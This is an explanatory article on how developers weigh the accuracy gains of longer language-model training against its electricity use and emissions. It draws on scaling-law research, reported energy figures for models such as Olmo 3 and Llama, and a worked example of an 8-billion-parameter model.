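# Accuracy versus Energy in Training AI Models: Weighing the Gains, the Costs and the Values Behind the Choice

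## What a developer chooses when training a model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The model behind a chatbot predicts what comes next in a text, and a medical model might predict a diagnosis from an X-ray. Developers *train* a model by running it over a large body of data and correcting it a little after each mistake. More training usually makes the model more accurate, but it also uses more electricity, and each further gain tends to require more than the last. A developer therefore has to decide how much to train the model. This decision affects people outside the project, because power plants pollute and the data often comes from people who have never heard of the model.

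### Training, loss and accuracy

Most present-day models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a *parameter* or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the model makes a prediction and, where the prediction is wrong, an algorithm strengthens some connections and weakens others.

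A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI models, counts a token as about three quarters of a word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that did.

*Loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are, and training reduces it. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on that token. At 90%, the loss would be about 0.11.

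*Accuracy* is the share of test cases that a model gets right, and it can behave differently from loss. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest probability. Raising the right option from 50% to 90% lowers the loss considerably but doesn't change accuracy, because the model already had the question right. Raising it from 30% to 40%, past a wrong option at 35%, lowers the loss by less but changes the model's answer from wrong to right. Over thousands of questions, loss and accuracy generally improve together, but only loosely. This is awkward for a developer, because training directly reduces loss, while accuracy is closer to what users want.

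### Size, data and length

The developer sets the number of parameters (N), the amount of data, and the length of training, meaning how many times the program goes over that data. In language models, the amount of data and the length of training are nearly the same choice. Most of the models in Epoch AI's table of training data went through their text about once, so a longer run needs more text, and the number of tokens processed (D) covers both. One exception is CodeT5+, a 2023 model for programming, which went over its 51.5 billion tokens almost eleven times.

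Why does each of these add computation? For every token, the program multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter to make its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The unit for counting them is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run comes to approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Doubling either the model's size or the amount of training text doubles the computation, and doubling both quadruples it. For Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the formula gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

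Operations use electricity because chips perform them at a limited rate and draw power the whole time. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the power use of the graphics chips training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that they drew an average of more than 600 watts each while working. Doubling the number of operations means running the same chips for about twice as long.

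Measurements from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follow the formula closely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the main training used 304 megawatt-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,423 megawatt-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, both on the same 6 trillion tokens. The larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters and used 4.7 times as much electricity. A later stage trained the smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, a sixtieth as many as in the main training, and used about 5 megawatt-hours, also a sixtieth as much.

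### A model with 8 billion parameters

Suppose a developer has settled on a language model with 8 billion parameters and is choosing between three training runs.

| Tokens | Words, roughly | Tokens per parameter | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 trillion | 120 billion | 20 | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| 1.6 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 200 | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 16 trillion | 12 trillion | 2,000 | 7.7 × 10²³ |

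This is a small model by current standards. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training compute of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP, about 130 times that of the longest run in the table.

The shortest run is based on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed budget of FLOP between a bigger model and more text. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one, Gopher, trained on four times as many tokens, would make the best use of Gopher's budget. They then trained a model of that size, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that gives 0.16 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters.

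Researchers call a combination of model size and training data "compute-optimal" when it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. A model can keep improving when trained on more data than that. Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about 200 billion tokens, trained the model on up to 15 trillion, and reported that its performance was still rising.

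Meta said a larger model could have matched the small one with less training computation, but the small model takes less computation every time someone uses it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the long runs as a trade of training computation for efficiency in use. Other developers have done the same. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of tokens to parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. The two longer runs in the table, at 10 and 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, fall on either side of that figure.

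Before choosing, the developer would want to know how much accuracy each tenfold step adds on the tasks users will bring, how much electricity it takes, and which power plants supply it. The number of future users matters too, since a long training run makes more sense for a model that will answer billions of requests. The developer would also have to find another 14 trillion tokens of text, some of which will contain personal details.

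It also helps to know whether another method can reach the same accuracy with less energy. One candidate is *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, though the larger model must be trained first. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens to teach smaller models in Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss family. The smaller models were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens each and were competitive with others of similar size.

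### Where the electricity goes

The formula covers a single run, but developing a model takes many. The *final training run* produces the released model. Earlier runs include trials to choose settings and data mixtures, tests of ideas that do not work out, and runs that crash. Morrison and colleagues found that this development work took 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used company finances to estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The shares of actual operations may differ from these shares of spending because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The figures in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) suggest a similar pattern. Logged training runs used roughly 2 million of the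 project's 9 million chip-hours, although the remainder includes some later training and testing as well as experiments. For the developer with three options, much of the project's computing may therefore be needed whichever run it chooses.

After the main training on text, developers usually train the model further. One method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, need a lot of it. The attempts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens. The training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 megawatt-hours, 87% of it to generate attempts, while training the base model used 1,515. Including experiments, reinforcement learning took 17%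 of the project's chip-hours.

Later training matters more than it did when the Chinchilla paper came out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more data. The choice between 0.16 and 16 trillion tokens therefore only partly determines how good the finished model is.

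The last stage is *inference*, running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. But in simulations with Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the example, Morrison and colleagues found that between 9 billion and 276 billion requests would produce as much carbon dioxide as the training had. The low figure applies when requests arrive one at a time, and the high one when the chip can process them in large batches. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a service of that size would pass the low figure once each user had sent nine or ten requests.

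### How the question arose

Using more data and computing power to improve accuracy became the accepted route to progress after one competition, the ImageNet challenge, in which entrants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Dotan and Milli (2020) recount in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that nobody entered a modern, many-layered neural network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were many-layered neural networks.

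AlexNet's developers wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Other researchers acted on this. The computation behind leading results had been doubling about every two years, but after 2012 it doubled about every three and a half months. Dotan and Milli see this as a change in what researchers counted as progress, as well as a win for a better method. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published the first energy estimates for training language models in 2019, seven years after AlexNet.

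### The ethical question

Stopping the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.16 trillion tokens gives up useful accuracy. A student, for example, might get a wrong explanation where a better model would have given a right one. Continuing to 16 trillion tokens takes a hundred times the computation and text. If the same people got the benefits and bore the burdens, they could weigh the choice like any other expense, but they are often different people. The company and its users get the better model, while the neighbours of a gas-fired power plant get the exhaust, and the people whose writing went into the data may get nothing. This leaves open how much energy and data a gain in accuracy is worth, and who should decide in such cases.

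Any answer puts some values ahead of others, and this order of priority is called a *value hierarchy*. Someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy leaves out the nuts even though the dish tastes better with them. The cook puts safety before flavour, but may never have thought of it that way. A developer who trains to 16 trillion tokens for a small gain, without ever looking at the electricity, has put accuracy before energy, whether or not anyone on the team would defend that order. The order only matters when the values conflict. A cook who has an equally tasty recipe without nuts gives up nothing, and neither does a developer who finds a way to reach the same accuracy with half the electricity.

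## Estimating how much accuracy more training will buy

A developer can't afford to train the 8-billion-parameter model three times and keep the run with the best value. Instead, developers usually train many small models, record the loss each one reaches, and fit a formula to the results to predict the planned run's loss. Researchers call this formula a *scaling law*, though it only summarises measurements and is no more certain than they are.

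### A formula for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of training, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The other five letters are constants, which researchers choose so that the formula matches the losses they measured.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. Many words could follow "She opened the door and saw a", and the predictor would have to spread its probability among them. The second term, A/Nᵃ, is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and it remains however long the training goes on. The third, B/Dᵇ, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

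The exponents a and b set how fast the penalties shrink. From more than 400 models, the DeepMind team arrived at E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With b at 0.28, ten times as much text multiplies the data penalty by 10⁻⁰·²⁸, or about 0.52. Each tenfold increase therefore removes roughly half of whatever penalty is left, and the next one removes half of a smaller amount. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives these values, which are rounded:

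| Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 trillion | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.16 | |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.17 | 0.16 | 2.02 | 0.14 |
| 16 trillion | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.95 | 0.07 |

The second tenfold increase lowers the loss about half as much as the first. It also takes ten times as many extra tokens, so each extra token lowers the loss about a twentieth as much. A loss of 2.16 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 11.5% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.95 means about 14.3%.

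With these constants, the loss of a model this size would stay above 1.86, the floor plus the size penalty, however much text it was trained on. A model with 80 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens would need the same computation as the longest run and would reach 1.93, slightly better than the longest run's 1.95. A developer who picks the longest run gets a slightly higher loss but a model a tenth of the size.

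### Dividing computation between size and data

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as size, data or computation grew, provided the other two were not limiting it. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that developers should spend extra computation (C) mostly on size, with the best number of parameters growing as C⁰·⁷³ and the data as only C⁰·²⁷. For a budget ten times as large, that means a model about 5.5 times as big and 1.8 times as much text.

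Several of the largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. The DeepMind team concluded instead that model size and data should grow by the same factor, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

Part of the disagreement came from the schedule for shrinking the size of each correction during training, which is normally planned for the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. A model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule was planned for that length, so this method underestimated how well models could do with less text. According to the DeepMind team, this contributed to the preference for larger models.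 The team also tested both recipes at 10²¹ FLOP, and its own 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed the older advice.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well since then. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts printed in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. They redid the analysis with three different counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. But the rule is for choosing a model's size, and the developer in the example has already settled on 8 billion parameters. The developer now needs to estimate how much more text would help far beyond that ratio, and the constants for that estimate are much less certain.

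### How far to trust the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The constants in the DeepMind paper fit these points badly, partly because they had been rounded. Writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other reason was a setting that made the fitting program stop before it had found the best match. The published margins of error were also a sign of a problem, because DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify margins that narrow.

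The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They change the running example considerably:

| Constants | Loss at 0.16 trillion tokens | At 1.6 trillion | At 16 trillion | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 52% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.16 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 43% |

The two versions agree on the shortest run but diverge on the longer ones. With the refitted constants, the lowest loss an 8-billion-parameter model could reach is 1.99, so after the longest run, further training could lower the loss by at most 0.03. The divergence isn't surprising, because the original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, while the middle run is about three times as long and the longest is 32 times as long.

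The formula may also have the wrong shape. Because it simply adds the two penalties, extra text lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against two large sets of training runs and found that extra text helps larger models more. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ + E

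When k is 1, this is the old formula. The two main sets of runs gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45, but the original Chinchilla data and a set of runs on program code gave values closer to 1, and there the new formula did no better than the old one. On runs with more text than any used in the fitting, the old formula had an average error of 1.98% in one set and 1.44% in the other, compared with 0.88% and 0.58% for the new one. On a loss of 2, a 2% error amounts to 0.04, which is as large as the entire second gain under the refitted constants.

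With the rounded constants that Videau and colleagues report, the second gain in the running example is about half the first for one set of runs and about a third for the other. So the four fits roughly agree on how steeply the returns diminish, with the second gain between a third and a half of the first, but they agree much less on where the loss ends up. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a related formula to two sets of runs and also got very different constants. In one case the floor was near zero, which would imply that text is almost perfectly predictable.

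The floor is hard to pin down because no run gets close to it. Over the range that researchers can measure, a curve that drops quickly towards a high floor looks much like one that drops slowly towards a low floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, fitted the standard formula in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation measured, the estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the spread came from sloppy fitting, but on artificial data even two nearly perfect fits differed by a factor of 75.

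Such large factors arise because the curves are nearly flat, so a tiny difference in height between two curves makes a huge difference in where they cross a given level. In the running example, the predicted loss reaches 2.02 after 1.6 trillion tokens with the 2022 constants, but only after 16 trillion with the refitted ones.

The developer may not learn this from published margins of error. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals that should have contained the true results 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time beyond the fitted range. As a precaution, the developer can leave the most expensive test runs out of the fitting and see whether the formula predicts them. Even then, the longest run in the example is well beyond the range of the test runs.

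### From loss to accuracy

Even if the developer knew that the last step would lower the loss by 0.07, what users noticed would depend heavily on the task. For example, a ten-token answer might count as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 90% succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 95% per token, it succeeds about 60% of the time, although its loss on those tokens has fallen by only 0.05. On questions that a model already answers almost perfectly, the same fall in loss would make almost no difference.

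A small fall in loss can come with large gains on some tasks and worse results on a few others, as happened with Chinchilla and Gopher. The 2022 formula puts their losses at 1.94 and 1.99, a gap slightly smaller than the last step in the running example. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also scored almost 11 points higher on a reading test for high-school students and about 3 points higher on predicting the last word of a passage. But it did worse in four of the exam subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%.

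Researchers often forecast accuracy in two steps, first predicting loss from the amount of computation used in training and then accuracy from the loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this method but warns that loss alone doesn't always predict performance on tasks, particularly when the models have learned from different data. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a smooth average trend can also hide groups of test data on which models improve much less. A developer serving speakers of a minority dialect, for example, would have to measure the gain on that dialect separately.

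### An older forecast from image recognition

Earlier research had suggested a simpler rule for image models. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Chen Sun and colleagues (2017) trained models on up to 300 million pictures and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase in data added the same number of points. Under the formula for loss, by contrast, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The logarithmic pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

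In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020, later revised), Neil Thompson and colleagues used results from 1,527 papers to relate performance to computing power and estimate how much computation further progress would take. Under the more optimistic of their assumptions, reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take another 567 times as much computation. That error rate counts only a model's first guess. The ImageNet competition that AlexNet won allowed five guesses, and by that easier measure models had passed 5% years earlier.

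The forecast is difficult to check because researchers turned to language models after Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0% on ImageNet in 2022. The target of a 5% error rate was also doubtful. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the ImageNet test data were wrong, so a model that met the target would have to reproduce some of the mistakes.

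Thompson and colleagues also concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Developers have so far been willing to pay for more computation. A recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 170 times as much as Chinchilla took in 2022. If the conclusion is read as a prediction that cost would soon stop progress, it has been wrong so far, though this doesn't show that the growth is environmentally sustainable. Their expectation that continued progress would need more efficient methods has held up better, because developers found many.

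### Why capability kept rising

Progress in AI models isn't slowing, even though returns diminish so steeply. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI, which produces the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

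The two findings are compatible. A scaling law describes the effect of multiplying training computation while changing nothing else, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. An index of capability can also keep rising while loss barely changes, for the same reasons that apply to individual tasks.

Lu (2026) offers a further explanation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*. A scaling law measures computation as an abstract count of operations and doesn't specify the resources they use in practice. If engineers reduce the resources each operation needs, developers can keep moving along the same flattening curve without their total resource use growing as fast. This seems right, but making the next step easier to take doesn't make it any more valuable.

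*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a reasonable estimate of how much of the rise from 2012 to 2023 came from size and data. It found that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, but that the growth in computation contributed even more. It measured performance by how well models predicted text, so it missed most of what reinforcement learning adds.

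For the years since then, the index can't separate the effect of size and data from that of the later training and longer reasoning that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises, because each score reflects all of a finished model's training and reasoning time. A developer therefore shouldn't expect 14 points a year from more text alone, since increasing an 8-billion-parameter model's training data from 1.6 to 16 trillion tokens is only one of the several improvements behind that figure.

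### Finding enough good text

The scaling formulas also assume that every token is equally useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how much the usefulness of text can vary. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, kept the most similar tenth, and trained more than 500 models to compare this method with other ways of choosing text. Models trained on the selected documents reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation required with a strong existing filter, and about a fifth of that required with unfiltered text. Choosing documents for particular benchmarks reduced the models' broader ability somewhat, but a version aimed at 39 different benchmarks still matched or beat the existing filter.

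However, a strict filter leaves less text. One of the collections in that study holds 24 trillion tokens, many of them near-duplicates, and keeping a tenth would leave 2.4 trillion. That would be enough for the middle run in the example, but the longest would have to go over the same text almost seven times. The study also found that looser filters work better for larger training budgets, with the best share to keep rising from 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30% at 10²³. Keeping 30% would leave about 7 trillion tokens, which the longest run would go over a little more than twice. These shares come from models trained close to the compute-optimal ratio, and a run with 2,000 tokens per parameter would presumably do better with an even looser filter.

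In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text for up to four passes lowered the loss almost as much as fresh text would have. After that, the benefit of each further pass shrank towards zero. Two passes would therefore work almost as well for the developer as fresh text, but seven would lower the loss clearly less than the formula predicts for 16 trillion fresh tokens.

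For the largest models, the total supply of text becomes a concern. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The longest run in the example needs only about a twentieth of that, so its developer is more likely to run short of good text, or of text it has permission to use, than of text overall.

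Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built repetition into the formula by counting the distinct examples separately from the total number a model sees. They write the loss as

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and h adds up three penalties. The first shrinks as the model grows, and the second as it sees more examples, whether new or repeated. The third is for *overfitting*, which means learning the peculiarities of the training data instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. It grows with the size of the model and shrinks only when there are more distinct examples, so longer training doesn't help. In 16 of 18 tests on larger runs than those used for fitting, this formula predicted the loss better than any of the five alternatives.

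With little data, the third penalty can make a bigger model worse. When Bryant and Liu trained models to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters, and larger models did worse however long they trained. Their formula also includes the price of data. If data is free, its result matches Chinchilla's, and as data becomes more expensive it favours fewer distinct examples and more passes over them. A hospital that has to pay specialists to label every scan may therefore do better to reuse the scans it has than to pay for more.

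## Estimating the energy and the emissions

A developer who knows how many operations a training run needs can calculate its electricity use with simple arithmetic, and its emissions with one more multiplication. Published figures for similar models still differ several-fold, partly because the inputs are uncertain and partly because people count different things.

### From operations to tonnes

The longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The time this takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, which developers have used for many recent models, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. In practice, chips run below their maximum speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Utilisation* is the share of the maximum speed that a run achieves. At a utilisation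 of 40%, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the longest run takes about 540,000 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on a thousand chips.

Each chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, which draw power too. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues multiplied the chips' power by 1.74 to allow for this equipment, so a chip drawing 600 watts counts as about 1,040. The example rounds this to 1 kilowatt. Cooling and losses in the building's power supply come on top. The usual measure of these is *power usage effectiveness*, the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. A value of 1.2 means an extra 20%. The longest run therefore uses

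540,000 hours × 1 kW × 1.2 ≈ 650,000 kWh, or 650 megawatt-hours (MWh)

The last step is to multiply by the carbon intensity of the electricity. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 650 MWh means 260 tonnes. (Most published figures include methane and other greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

| Tokens | Chip-hours | Electricity (MWh) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
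|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 trillion | 5,400 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.6 trillion | 54,000 | 65 | 26 |
| 16 trillion | 540,000 | 650 | 260 |

An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky. The shortest run therefore needs less electricity than one household uses in a year, and the longest needs about as much as 60 households do. The longest run emits about 1.4 times as much as a full passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the jet's emissions at 180 tonnes.

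### Checking the estimate against real runs

The same assumptions give 212 MWh for the main training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 6 trillion tokens, but the reported figure is 304 MWh, over 40% higher. The power per chip was close to the assumed 1 kilowatt, so most of the gap must come from lower utilisation than assumed. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million chip-hours, which implies that its chips ran at about 28% of their maximum speed. The longest run in the example would use about 930 MWh at the 7-billion-parameter model's efficiency.

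Reported figures for two other models give even higher energy estimates. Morrison and colleagues reported 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family, which trained on 4 trillion tokens. That figure excludes the rest of the server. Multiplying it by the factor of 1.74 to include the rest, then scaling up to the longest run, gives about 1,250 MWh. Meta reported 420 tonnes of emissions for Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the model in the example and trained on almost as much text. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would correspond to 1,050 MWh.

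So a well-tuned run would use 650 MWh, but a cautious developer would plan for 1,000 MWh or more, because low utilisation is common. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) compared the computation and chip-hours of past training runs and calculated a typical utilisation of about 27%. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on older chips in 2020, it was about 20%. An error in the assumed utilisation affects all three options in about the same proportion, so the longest run still uses about a hundred times as much electricity as the shortest.

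### What developers have disclosed

Few companies publish the energy use of their models, and those that do include different things in the total. The table combines developers' figures with outside estimates.

| Model | Year | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1,287 | 552 | Final run, with servers and cooling |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 433 | 25 | Final run, electricity only |
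| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 81 | 31 | Final run, assuming chips at full power |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 32,800 | 15,000 | Final run and hardware manufacture (outside estimate) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | – | 420 | Final run, assuming chips at full power |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 157 | 52 | Final run, measured chip power and cooling |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | – | 20,400 | Training, 18 months of use and hardware manufacture |
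| Olmo 3, all versions | 2025 | 12,300 | 4,251 | Whole project; the emissions also include hardware manufacture |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 320,000 | – | Final run (outside estimate) |

GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, are almost the same size, with 175 and 176 billion parameters. Training GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity but caused 22 times the emissions. The rest of the gap comes from differences in how the electricity was generated. The estimate for GPT-3 assumes the average American mix, at 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. BLOOM trained in France, on a grid that *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, puts at 57 grams. At the American average, *BLOOM* (2022) would have reported about 186 tonnes of emissions instead of 25.

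The figure for Mistral Large 2 comes from a life-cycle analysis that its developer, the French company Mistral AI, published in 2025. This figure has the widest boundary in the table, but it combines training with use, so it can't be compared directly with the figure for a final training run.

Ostrovsky says only that the final training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If this means household electricity, the run used about 17,000 MWh. That is roughly half the estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier, so this reading seems implausible. If it means all the energy Americans use, including for driving and industry, the figure is around 80 MWh per person and about 320,000 MWh in total, or about 500 times the energy of the longest run in the example.

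### How a famous estimate went wrong

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran several language models on their own chips for up to a day, recorded the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported. They added 58% for data-centre overhead and used the average carbon intensity of American electricity to estimate emissions.

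Most of the estimates were modest. Training the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model whose design underlies nearly all of today's language models, emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide. The estimate that became famous was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. It was for a *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. This search, by researchers at Google, had raised a translation score by just 0.1 points.

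Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google and had access to its records, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, lower than Strubell and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 88. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search tested full-size models, but it used a small stand-in task, so their estimate of the computation was 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five arose because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than they had assumed. Outsiders could easily make this mistake because the published paper on the search did not make the stand-in task obvious and gave no energy figures.

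Some readers then made the bigger mistake of taking the 284 tonnes, an estimate for the whole search, as the emissions from training one model. A developer runs such a search once, and other projects can reuse the design it finds. Google used this design for a chatbot called Meena and saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that training the resulting model once emits only 2.4 kilograms, so these readers were wrong by a factor of about 120,000. But the 2.4 kilograms include credit for Google's purchases of clean power. The 2021 paper also gives the figure without that credit, 14.3 kilograms, which would reduce the factor to about 20,000.

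Another of Strubell and colleagues' estimates has held up much better. They counted 4,789 training jobs over about six months in the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing sentences. They estimated that a single training run of the final model caused 39 pounds of emissions, compared with 78,468 pounds for all the jobs together.

### What the final run leaves out

Developers usually report only the final training run. That run accounted for less than a quarter of research computing costs at each of the three companies Denain and Wu studied, about 18% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, and about 37% of the BLOOM project's computing emissions. The final run's share seems to be shrinking as training gains more stages, because each stage needs its own experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's main training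 stage, but over 91% in every later stage.

If the longest run in the example were 18% of its project, the whole project would use about 3,600 MWh and emit over 1,400 tonnes. This is the right figure for judging whether the model should be built at all. Multiplying each of the three options by the same factor would be wrong, though, because most of the experiments come before the choice and use the same amount of energy whichever run the developer picks. Choosing the longest run instead of the middle one adds about 585 MWh to the total.

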